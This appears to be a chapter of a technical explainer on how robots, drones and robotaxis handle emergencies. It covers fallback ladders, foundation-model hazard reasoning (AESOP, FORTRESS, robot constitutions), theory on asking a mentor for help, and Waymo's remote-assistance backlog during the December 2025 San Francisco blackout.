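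One response is to wait for a second alarm. If errors in successive moments were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms from 1% to 0.01% and detection only from 99% to 98%. About half the alarms would then be correct. But successive camera images are nearly the same, so an error in one usually recurs in the next, and the gain may be small. Waiting also uses up part of the recovery set, because a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second.

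It is usually better to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm can make the car slow down, which does little harm if the alarm is false and enlarges the recovery set if it is correct. The car then has more time to check whether the alarm is correct, and can reserve hard braking for a stronger alarm.

### When no safe action remains

Sometimes the alarm comes too late, or the situation was never recoverable. A monitor that only separates safe actions from unsafe ones can't help choose between actions then, because all of them are unsafe. The system also needs a way to prefer the less harmful ones. In the braking example, a car 15 metres from the obstacle will hit it whatever it does in its lane, but braking fully reduces the impact speed from 50 to about 35 km/h, which halves the energy of the crash.

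The simplest is a fallback ladder, a list of responses in order of preference in which each needs less to work than the one before:

1. Continue slowly to the nearest parking place, which requires nearly everything to work.
2. Stop on the hard shoulder, which requires a shoulder and a view of the lane beside the car.
3. Stop in the lane, which requires the car to know where the lane is.
4. Brake hard in a straight line, which requires only brakes and grip.

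The controller picks the first response whose requirements it can meet. A ladder is easy to check and quick to use, and its last response is always one the car can attempt. But its order is fixed in advance, while the best response depends on the situation. For example, stopping in the lane may be better than crossing two lanes to reach the shoulder. The requirement checks can also be wrong, as when Cruise's software pulled over after misreading a collision. And each rung has its own recovery set, so a car that spends a second trying to reach the shoulder may no longer have room to stop in its lane.

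Designers can instead have the controller compare the predicted harm of each action that is still possible, whether a formula or a language model makes the prediction. In model predictive control, a common way to do this is to let the planner break a limit at a price:

minimise J(u) + ρ·s  
subject to: plan u breaks the limit by at most s, with s ≥ 0

J is the ordinary cost of plan u, and ρ is a large penalty. If some plan respects the limit, a large enough ρ makes the planner choose s = 0. If none does, the planner still returns an action that breaks the limit as little as possible. The comparison drone that came down in the unsafe strip used this kind of planner. Sinha and colleagues point out that without the softened limit, it would have reported that no plan existed, which would not help a drone in flight. But softening the limit can't restore an escape route that the controller gave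 up earlier.

Designers can also set a bound on the violation when they train or check a controller. The calculation that Gupta and colleagues use to label images provides a suitable measure:

V(x) = lowest value of l along the path that starts at x

For their aircraft, l can be the distance to the edge of the runway, negative once the aircraft is off the runway. A V of −0.5 then means the aircraft goes at most half a metre onto the grass, and a V of −8 means at most eight metres. Gupta and colleagues use only the sign of V, so both count equally as failures. A designer could instead require V ≥ −b for some tolerated depth b, and train the controller until it meets that bound from every state in a chosen range.

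Limiting how far the aircraft goes past the runway edge is an achievable goal. An aircraft already sliding toward the edge may have no way to stay on the runway, so a rule that forbids every violation gives training no reason to prefer going half a metre over the edge to going eight. The limit can also vary by location, such as a metre beside empty grass and zero beside a parked fuel lorry. However, the limit holds only if the model of the aircraft is right, and distance past the edge measures harm only as well as the designers' map shows what is there. Half a metre may be too far if someone missing from the map is standing on the grass.

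## Letting a foundation model choose the response

A delivery drone may have to land quickly when the flat roof below it is on fire. Its cameras and motors work, so it could land there accurately, but it should land elsewhere. A fallback ladder puts its responses in a fixed order and a map shows only what somebody has put on it, so neither helps the drone avoid the fire. The drone's own training may not have included burning roofs, but a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data such as text and images from the internet, has almost certainly been trained on many descriptions of burning buildings. Designers can therefore let the foundation model choose where to land.

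*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* describes Tesla's Autopilot disengaging because of unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck, and Tesla cars braking for pictures of stop signs on billboards. No single component had failed. Any human driver knows that a stop sign in an advertisement doesn't apply to traffic, but the cars lacked this knowledge.

### AESOP: keeping options open during the wait

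A large language model may need several seconds to answer a question, and a moving drone can lose its best options in that time. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system that combines a fast anomaly check, a slow language model and a planner.

The fast check tests only whether a scene is unusual. An object detector turns the camera image into a short description, and a small language model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If e is the embedding of the current scene and eᵢ is that of recorded ordinary scene i, the simplest version of the check computes

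anomaly score = − max over i of (eᵢ · e) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖e‖)

The fraction measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, so the score is high when no recorded scene is very similar to the current one. Detection and embedding took about a twentieth of a second on the drone's own computer.

If the score crosses a threshold, the slow model receives the description and a list of possible responses. It outputs either "continue" or one of the fallbacks. "Continue" is the right output for a keyboard on the ground, for example, which is unusual but no reason to abort a landing.

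The planner's job is to keep the fallbacks available until the answer arrives. The fallback-safe controller in the previous section made its trip plan and its fallback plan start with the same action. AESOP plans a route to each of several recovery regions and extends this condition to cover the wait. If the answer takes at most K steps, the plans must satisfy

first action of the trip plan = first action of every fallback plan  
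actions 0 to K of fallback plan i = actions 0 to K of fallback plan j, for all i and j

After an alarm, the drone flies the stretch that all its fallback plans share, usually slowing down. It then either follows the plan the language model chose or resumes its trip.

The researchers simulated 500 flights in which a hazard appeared at a random moment and the language model took up to 1.5 seconds to answer. With AESOP, the drone always reached the landing place that the model chose. The earlier controller, which kept fallback plans but continued its trip while waiting for the answer, reached it in 23% of flights. A controller that looked for a route only after the answer arrived reached it in 15%.

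AESOP's 100% result follows from its design and doesn't show that the language model chose well. Sinha and colleagues tested the model's judgement separately, on written descriptions of unusual scenes an air taxi might encounter. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. Without it, GPT-4 did so in only 65% of the dangerous scenes. The tests didn't score which fallback the model picked, and the researchers say that the correctness of its choices needs further analysis.

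GPT-4 was more accurate but took 18.9 seconds on average to reason step by step, so the researchers flew their real drone with GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds. In the written tests, GPT-3.5 had identified 82% of the dangerous scenes and called for a fallback in 28% of the harmless ones. It did well in the staged flights, where it sent the drone to a second landing pad when another drone occupied the first, and to a holding area when both were taken. The drone flew at less than 1 metre per second, which gave the model time to respond.

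### FORTRESS: reasoning before the alarm

AESOP's designers had to define the landing places in advance, and the drone had to wait for the language model during the emergency. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, dealt with both problems by doing the slow reasoning during ordinary flight. Their system, FORTRESS, works as follows:

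1. From time to time, a vision-language model searches the camera image for places that fit a written strategy, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". The system stores their positions.
2. A language model lists the dangers that the robot might meet in its surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature".
3. When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, a small embedding model compares the objects along possible routes with the listed dangers, and a planner looks for a safe route to one of the stored places.

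The comparison uses the distance between two embeddings, d = 1 − cosine similarity. A point x on the route is unsafe with respect to danger φ if

d(objects near x, φ) < Δ_φ

Designers set the threshold Δ_φ so that nearly all descriptions from the robot's safe operation are further than Δ_φ from φ, which requires no recordings of accidents. On a building site, a four-legged robot's system accepted a ladder and a person separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder as a risk of "worker injury".

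The planner then looks for the path with the lowest worst-case score:

minimise over paths: max over dangers φ and points x of [ Δ_φ − d(objects near x, φ) ]

Physical obstacles also count as dangers. If the best score is still above zero, the path crosses an unsafe area, and the planner tries another landing place. The score measures similarity to a phrase, not the severity of harm, so it doesn't distinguish a path that risks a scratched car from one that risks a crushed foot. Ganai and colleagues leave to future work the problem of limiting damage once a collision or fire has started.

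On the drone, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model, but both were done before the alarm. After the alarm, checking a scene took 0.011 seconds and planning a route took 1.28 seconds. That is quick for a drone that can hover, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about 18 metres in 1.28 seconds, most of the distance it needs to stop on a dry road.

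The researchers tested the planning in a simulated city where the drone had to land on a roof and some roofs held people, cars or fire engines. FORTRESS produced a safe plan more than 90% of the time, and in the remaining cases it found something dangerous on every roof. A planner based on AESOP's, which avoided only collisions, chose routes into dangerous places such as a rooftop party. A third method kept 4 metres away from every object it detected and often found no route at all. All three found landing places the same way and used the same path planner, so the comparison shows the value of telling dangerous objects from harmless ones. It doesn't test the full AESOP system, in which a language model chooses the response.

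FORTRESS's accuracy at recognising danger depended heavily on the embedding model. The table gives balanced accuracy on dangerous and safe scenes:

| Method | Boat (written scenes) | Car (written scenes) | Four-legged robot (real data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
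| Asking the reasoning model o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 87% |

Ganai and colleagues emphasise the best result for each setting, which is at least 90% and beats asking a reasoning model directly. But a designer who used the written scenes to choose a model would have picked Voyage AI and got 73% on the real robot. Asking o3-mini took about three seconds. Its best accuracy was lower, but its results varied much less.

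### A boat that reads the scene

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a real boat. Conventional collision avoidance treats a buoy with a diver's flag as a small object to steer around, but the flag means people may be underwater nearby. The new system marks the water in a camera image, draws numbered paths on it, and has a vision-language model pick a path or hold the boat in place.

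The researchers collected 40 harbour scenes with fires, diver's flags, people in the water or warning signs, and asked at least 11 people to mark the acceptable choices in each. GPT-5 picked an acceptable one in 68% of scenes. Always holding position was acceptable in 45%, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. GPT-5 beat the starboard rule by seven scenes, and the 95% intervals overlap (52–80% against 35–65%). It probably chose better than the simple rules, but 40 scenes are too few to tell by how much.

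In simulations of the ten fire scenes, GPT-5's choices left the boat on average 0.3 metres closer to the fire after ten seconds than if it had stayed still, but 3.5 metres further away after a minute. The boat moved at only one knot, about half a metre per second.

The models were much better at describing a scene than at choosing a path. The best model scored 0.87 out of 1 for recognising the hazard, explaining why it mattered and suggesting a general response. This score gives partial credit, so it isn't directly comparable with the 68%. However, Christensen and colleagues also found cases where a model described the hazard correctly and then chose a poor path. Writing "keep well clear of the divers" is easier than identifying which of a dozen numbered lines does so. Waymo's car had a similar gap between detection and action at the flooded road.

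Small cues caused most of the failures to recognise a hazard. Across all the models tested, 64% of the answers about diver's flags fell in the bottom quarter of scores, compared with 1% of the answers about fires. Some of these answers still recommended sensible actions, such as slowing down or keeping clear, so an operator who read only the recommendation might trust a system that had failed to detect the flag.

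### Written rules for robots

Designers can also give a foundation model written rules for its choices, but rules that work separately can conflict in an emergency. The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories must first protect humans, then obey orders, then preserve themselves. In one story, a robot on Mercury runs in circles because its orders send it toward a danger that the self-preservation rule tells it to avoid.

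Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call such a set of rules a robot constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They put it in the model's prompt with an image, a description of the robot's role and a proposed instruction, and ask whether the instruction breaks a rule. When the instruction was to leave a kitchen with the stove on, the model rejected it, cited the rule about hazards involving fire or electricity, and proposed turning off the stove first.

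The researchers generate many of the rules from imagined accidents. They start with an ordinary photograph of a home or office. A model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes it. The first model then writes several possible roles for the robot, good and bad instructions for each, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. The roles matter because a demolition robot may be right to pick up a chainsaw when a butler would be wrong to. Other examples come from hospital reports of injuries.

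A further step, auto-amending, revises rules that are too crude. It raised one generated constitution's agreement with people from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, higher than human-written rules or no rules. When the researchers used an adversarial or compromised model, long, detailed constitutions held up better than short, general ones, which depend more on the underlying model behaving well.

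These percentages come from the ASIMOV benchmark, which the same team released. It contains about 2.9 million instructions, most of them for training, and people labelled 1,140 of the test items. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on Google DeepMind's robot models, explains that the score is the share of yes-or-no answers that match human judgements of safety. A score of 84.3% means that about one answer in six differs from the human judgement. Approving a dangerous instruction and refusing a harmless one count equally as mistakes, although their consequences may be very different. The score also doesn't measure whether a robot could carry out the safer action in time.

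A yes-or-no test suits a robot that can refuse an instruction and wait for another. A robotaxi about to hit something may have only undesirable actions left, and labeling them all "undesirable" doesn't help it choose. The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, is closer to what the robotaxi needs. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), it adds videos and the robot's physical limits, and includes a question about how severe the most likely injury from an action would be. That corresponds to the severity C(o) in the formula for expected harm, but the formula also needs the probability of each outcome.

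Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, point out that prompts can request a behaviour but can't guarantee it, especially when the input is ambiguous. They study conversational systems for settings such as autism therapy, but the limitation applies to robots too. They describe a trade-off between safeguards that cover many situations weakly and ones that enforce a few limits strongly. For example, a constitution can mention hot stoves, nut allergies and small children, while a force limit on a robot's arm covers only one danger but applies whatever the model outputs.

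### When the model misreads the scene

A foundation model's training data covers a far wider range of situations than a robot controller's. In warehouse scenes written by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-4 separated dangerous anomalies from harmless ones without a mistake, although nobody had trained it for that robot. A controller would not have learned from ordinary package sorting that a leaking bleach bottle is dangerous. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its mistakes on the air-taxi scenes may overstate the error rate of current models.

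But the written scenes leave out much of the difficulty. A model that reads "rooftop on fire" doesn't have to detect the danger itself, whereas a real drone has to recognise the fire in a camera image. Sinha and colleagues measured part of this difference in a driving simulator. Their fast check was about 94% accurate when they corrected the object detector's mistakes by hand, and at best 70% accurate when they didn't. The detector had been trained on real photographs and often described simulated stop signs as pictures of stop signs, so it might do better on a real road.

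New surroundings also caused errors. One version of the fast check, which compared image embeddings directly without a written description, raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes when it had recordings of the same routes and on 57% when the routes were new. A robotaxi using this version in an unfamiliar district would keep interrupting its trip to consult the slow model.

Test scenes that a model helped to write may be easier than real emergencies in another way. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a generated instruction often reveals the answer. For example, "Grab the chainsaw and swing it around" would be dangerous in almost any room. Partly for this reason, they collected a smaller set of scenes by hand. The hazards a robot meets in practice may be more like the diver's flag, where nothing in the scene is obviously alarming.

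### How long an emergency can wait

Stopping a car from 50 km/h on a dry road takes about 2.8 seconds, including half a second before the brakes act. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to answer in the drone experiment. A car that braked at once would therefore stop before an answer that slow arrived. If it waited for the answer before braking, it would probably have hit a nearby obstacle by then.

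Smaller models are faster but may not be good enough. *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) compared several models on drones in poor visibility. Moondream 2 answered in 0.7 seconds on average but didn't fly the missions reliably. Another model took 2.7 seconds and put 99.2% of its answers in the correct format, yet succeeded in only a third of the degraded missions. Llama 3.2 Vision performed best but took 5.7 seconds.

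Designers can reduce the wait by giving the large model less to do. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026) uses a small image model to discard clearly unsuitable ground and consults the large model only about the difficult sites. It also suggests mapping landing risks for a whole region in advance. Like FORTRESS's stored roofs, such a map can become outdated, since a car park that is empty in the morning may hold a market in the afternoon.

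Robot arms can sometimes retreat instead of waiting. *SafeLoop* (2026) saves safe positions as the arm works and returns it to one when a predictor warns of a collision or a dropped object. This reduced the rate of hazards by 56–75% across several vision-language-action models. The method requires the robot to retrace its path, which is usually possible for an arm but not for a car on a motorway.

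The delay matters much less once a vehicle has stopped. If Cruise's robotaxi had waited before pulling over, a vision-language model could have examined the side camera's image of the trapped woman. The model might not have noticed her, though, since such models often missed the diver's flags.

### What engineers can check

A fixed response needs no reasoning, so a foundation model is worth using only if it chooses better. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the model reduces harm only if it is wrong less often than the fixed response. In the harbour scenes, the starboard rule was wrong half the time and GPT-5 about a third of the time, so the model was worth consulting if the boat could wait. If braking in lane were right in 95% of a car's emergencies, a model that chose wrongly in 10% would double the mistakes.

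Neither share is easy to estimate for emergencies that nobody has recorded. But engineers can check much of the system around the model by conventional means:

| Part of the system | What engineers can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback plans | The vehicle can reach each fallback within its physical limits, if the model of its motion is right | Whether the place is safe when the vehicle arrives |
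| Delay | A backup response starts if no answer arrives in time | Whether the backup suits the situation |
| Form of the answer | The answer names an option on the list | Whether it names the right one |
| Scene description | How often it is wrong on recorded scenes | How often it is wrong on new ones |

Sinha and colleagues prove that AESOP keeps at least one fallback within reach and arrives at the chosen one within a fixed time. The proof assumes that every answer from the foundation model arrives within K steps. For the real drone they set K at 4.3 seconds, which covered 95% of 500 test queries, so about one answer in 20 could be late. None was late in their flights, and they leave open how the system should choose a fallback when an answer is late. Ganai and colleagues prove that a robot following a FORTRESS plan stays out of the areas marked unsafe if it tracks its path closely enough.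 The proof doesn't cover dangers that the embedding model fails to mark.

Google DeepMind's robots also have separate low-level systems for dangers such as collisions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) identifies gaps that AI systems must still close to meet industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508, which grades how reliable a safety function must be. On the tests in ASIMOV-2.0, introduced in the paper, smaller and faster models typically did worse, and models had trouble staying within a robot's physical limits.

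For now, designers can limit the damage from a wrong choice by restricting the model to options that have passed the conventional checks. If a drone's only options are to land in a field, land in a car park or hover in a set place, the model can't choose to fly it into a wall, but it can still choose the field while children are playing there.

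## Asking a person for help

A person looking at the drone's camera image might notice the children in the field and send the drone to the car park instead. People recognise many dangers that nobody has listed. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to respond to requests for help from their cars, but a response takes time, and each operator can help only a limited number of cars.

### When an answer is worth the wait

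Asking is better than acting if the answer should prevent more harm than the delay causes. Let H₀ be the expected harm if the controller acts alone, H₁ the expected harm if it acts on the answer, c the harm from each second of waiting, and t the wait in seconds. The controller should ask when

H₀ − H₁ > c · t

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a junction where the traffic lights have gone dark, and it is unsure whether to go. In this invented example, the expected harm is 1 if the car goes on its own judgement and 0.1 if an operator checks first. While the car waits, it blocks other traffic, which adds 0.01 to the harm every second. The operator's check reduces the expected harm by 0.9, so asking is worthwhile if the answer arrives within 90 seconds. If the answer takes 30 seconds, the total harm is 0.4. If it takes 15 minutes, the total is 9.1, about nine times the harm of not asking.

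The break-even time depends heavily on where the car waits. At the kerb, c may be close to zero, so the car can wait for an hour, but in a motorway lane even five seconds may be too long. The simulated help action in *Learning to Be Cautious* involved no such delay.

### A guarantee that rests on a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, work out when a controller can learn to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, if it can consult a mentor. At each of T steps, the controller sees an input xₜ and either picks an action yₜ or asks the mentor, whose action it then takes. Let μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) be the chance that an action avoids catastrophe at that step. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of these, and the controller's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

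R = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Here π is the mentor's policy. The controller never observes μ, because people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The controller learns only from the mentor. The aim is for the regret to approach zero as T grows, while the controller asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

To carry an answer from one situation to another, the theory assumes local generalisation. The mentor's action for input x′ must be nearly as safe for a similar input x:

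| μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where L is a constant. Even this is not enough. The paper proves that for any algorithm whose share of questions shrinks to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. Such a controller can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, where an answer in one section reveals nothing about the next. If there are far more sections than questions, the controller has to guess in most of them.

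The guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. The algorithm mostly follows policies that have agreed with the mentor so far, and it asks a few questions at random to keep checking them. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every stored input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. This resembles a runtime monitor with a person as the fallback. If n numbers describe each input, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds grow as

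regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))  
questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

For a million steps, the bounds are 0.01 and 100,000 questions when n = 1, and about 0.52 and 720,000 questions when n = 10. They show that safe learning is possible in principle, but a camera image contains far more than ten numbers, so they guarantee very little for a robotaxi.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to worlds where an action can permanently change what happens next, and where the controller also has a job to do. In their simplest example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A controller that can't ask for help can't tell which is which before it tries one. Their algorithm's performance approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer, and the bound on questions improves to about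 530,000 for a million steps and n = 10. They describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and the algorithm as not ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, a requirement they compare to having a perfect novelty detector. Giving it recordings to start from could cut the number of questions considerably.

For emergencies, the theory's most important assumption is that the mentor answers within the same step, so a question never causes a delay and the mentor is never busy. The bounds limit the total number of questions but not how many arrive in the same minute. The controller is also only as safe as its mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe in it.

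*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that yields to a mentor policy as soon as a specified catastrophic event occurs. The agent's safety guarantees require that the mentors never cause such an event themselves, although each mentor has to start from the situation that earlier actions created. A remote driver has the same problem when taking over a car that is already going too fast into a bend.

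Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removes the mentor and lets the controller abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. If every input is far from anything familiar, the controller has no safe way to learn where acting would be beneficial. The method also requires abstaining to be harmless, which it may not be for a car in the middle of a junction.

### Asking too late

A controller also has to ask at the right moment. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. When such an agent was unusually uncertain which action to take, it asked a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. Across 1,000 levels, the first agent got the coin more often with this help than alone.

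But the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already run past the coin. It rarely asked at the coin, the only thing that had changed. A novelty detector that used the agent's internal features did better, but only about as well as asking at random moments. Asking at random clearly beat asking based on uncertainty, probably because more of the random requests came early in the level.

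To measure how much improvement was possible, the researchers trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Both did far better than all the other methods. The program given the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. Similarly, a robotaxi will have no reason to ask for help with a person under its wheels if it does not represent her.

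### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility, PG&E, said the outage began at 1:09 pm and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and officials advised residents to stay at home.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases a car asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed. The operator advises the car but doesn't take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the larger outage, its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

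Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which authorises paid robotaxi rides. The cars met dark signals from about noon and at first had no notable trouble. Around 5 pm, requests for help rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. The cars are designed to wait until someone answers, so some stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended service and began parking the cars or calling them back to depots. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

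Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

Most of the harm was to people outside the cars. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, reports on a hearing that city supervisors held in March 2026. At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City officials complained that Waymo once took almost an hour to respond to them. The authority also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had fewer cars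 than that in the area, so the figure probably counts stops rather than individual cars.

Waymo apologised at the hearing. It has since set up alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It also told the supervisors that it had created a triage system and given its emergency hotline staff more training. It declined to disclose how many operators it has for each car or how long its cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge the new arrangements could handle.

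### Blame for the backlog

Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout revealed an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's account, since a car that waited for an answer was doing what its designers intended. The Cyprus Mail reports that he called the blackout a warning and argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake.

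The same article quotes Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University who used to advise the US road safety regulator. She wants federal rules for remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both think companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. That seems sensible, because a few operators who can handle the checks for a small fleet may be overwhelmed when hundreds of cars need one at once.

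In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. He speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests for help could have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would explain. He also worries that a car might reject every suggestion the operator can make.

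Smith also thinks level 3 is arguably a better label than level 4 for a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Under SAE's definitions, a level 4 vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition without relying on a person, while a level 3 vehicle may need a person to take over. He has long wanted the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that companies can't count a car as safe just because it has stopped.

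### What California has done since

Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, with emergency provisions taking effect on 1 July. Companies must now answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can issue electronic orders closing an area to the cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the rules set qualifications and training for remote staff and require more reporting of immobilised vehicles. The DMV had proposed the rules eight months before the blackout, so they are not simply a response to it, though the DMV revised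 them again in January.

The 30-second deadline should help a fire crew that finds a robotaxi in its way. But it covers calls from first responders, not requests from cars, so a company could meet it while hundreds of cars were still waiting for help. An order to keep cars out of an area could do more to reduce the backlog, because cars don't send requests about junctions with failed traffic lights if they stay away from them.

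In May, the CPUC's staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and on 14 August they approved an expansion of its service. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that this review was narrow. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the blackout. The staff ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The commission is also working on broader rules. A proposed decision, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), went out to the parties on 4 September.

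### How a backlog grows

An invented example shows how quickly remote help can fail. Suppose a company has 20 operators and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they clear 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive each minute, then after m minutes

backlog = (60 − 40) · m

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting. At 40 a minute, a new request will wait 15 minutes before an operator looks at it.

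Asking stops being worthwhile long before that. At the dark junction described earlier, an answer had to arrive within 90 seconds. The operator needs 30 seconds, which leaves 60 for the queue. The wait reaches 60 seconds when the backlog reaches 40, which takes two minutes.

The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall to 30 a minute after half an hour, the operators handle only 10 more a minute than arrive and need another hour to clear the queue.

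The company would not notice this problem in ordinary operation. Suppose it has 800 cars and each asks for help about once an hour. That makes about 13 requests a minute, and 20 operators look like plenty. If the cars asked independently, a minute with more than 40 requests would occur less than once in a thousand years. But in a blackout the cars all become unsure for the same reason, and if each asks just once every 13 minutes, the operators receive about 60 requests a minute.

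Emergencies often affect many machines at once, whether the cause is an earthquake, a flood or a fault in shared software, as may have happened in Wuhan. Help is therefore scarcest when it is most needed. An emergency can also prevent people from helping. Waymo's facilities lost power during the blackout, and Smith points out that the cars could not have received any assistance if wireless communications had failed too.

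So each machine needs a safe way to wait that doesn't depend on an answer. For a robotaxi this mostly means asking sooner. If it asks 200 metres before a dark junction, it can pull in at the kerb when nobody replies, instead of blocking traffic at the stop line. AESOP similarly keeps a drone's landing places within reach until the language model answers.

### Shortening the queue and limiting the wait

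One answer can serve many cars. If an operator confirms that a district has lost power and the company tells the whole fleet, most cars there may not need to ask. If this settled half the requests in the invented example, they would fall from 60 to 30 a minute and no backlog would form. Waymo's blackout marker is one such remedy.

A mistake in a shared instruction affects every car too. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where following the rule for a four-way stop could be wrong. Telling the cars that the power is out is safer than telling them all to go. Cars that ask for help less often also act alone more often. How dangerous this is depends on how often operators had been preventing mistakes, which Waymo's account of the outage doesn't include. The cars' record of crossing 7,000 dark signals isn't enough to judge the danger, because operators may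 have approved an unknown number of those crossings.

A company can also answer the most harmful delays first. To keep the total harm from waiting low, operators should take the requests with the highest value of

priority = harm per second of waiting / seconds needed to answer

Suppose 30 of the 600 waiting cars are blocking a junction or an ambulance. Operators who take requests in order of arrival may need up to 15 minutes to reach some of them. If they take these 30 first, they reach them all within 45 seconds. But the company has to know which cars are in the way, and a car that fails to recognise an ambulance won't report that it is blocking one. The order should also take into account the vehicles stuck behind each car, because helping the fourth robotaxi in a jam achieves nothing while the first is still waiting.

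Prioritizing requests changes who waits, but the 600 requests still need answers. Each request takes up 1.5 seconds of the whole team's capacity, so a request with 600 others behind it adds 900 seconds of total waiting. If all those cars are blocking dark junctions, each causing 0.01 units of harm per second, the delay causes 9 units of harm, while the answer prevents only 0.9. A car that accounts for only its own wait will therefore request help too often during a surge.

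The last remedy is a time limit after which the controller acts alone. With a limit of 90 seconds, the worst case at the dark junction is 1.9 (0.9 for the wait and 1 for acting without advice), compared with 9.1 for a 15-minute wait. Telling the car the expected wait when it asks would be better still, because the car could then avoid waiting 90 seconds for an answer that will take 15 minutes.

If no answer comes in time, the car may have to act alone, but not necessarily by doing what it asked about. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it could take its turn as at a four-way stop, or turn away and park. After a collision that may have left someone underneath, it should stay where it is however long the answer takes, unless staying becomes more dangerous than moving. Designers therefore have to choose what the car does at the time limit for each kind of request.

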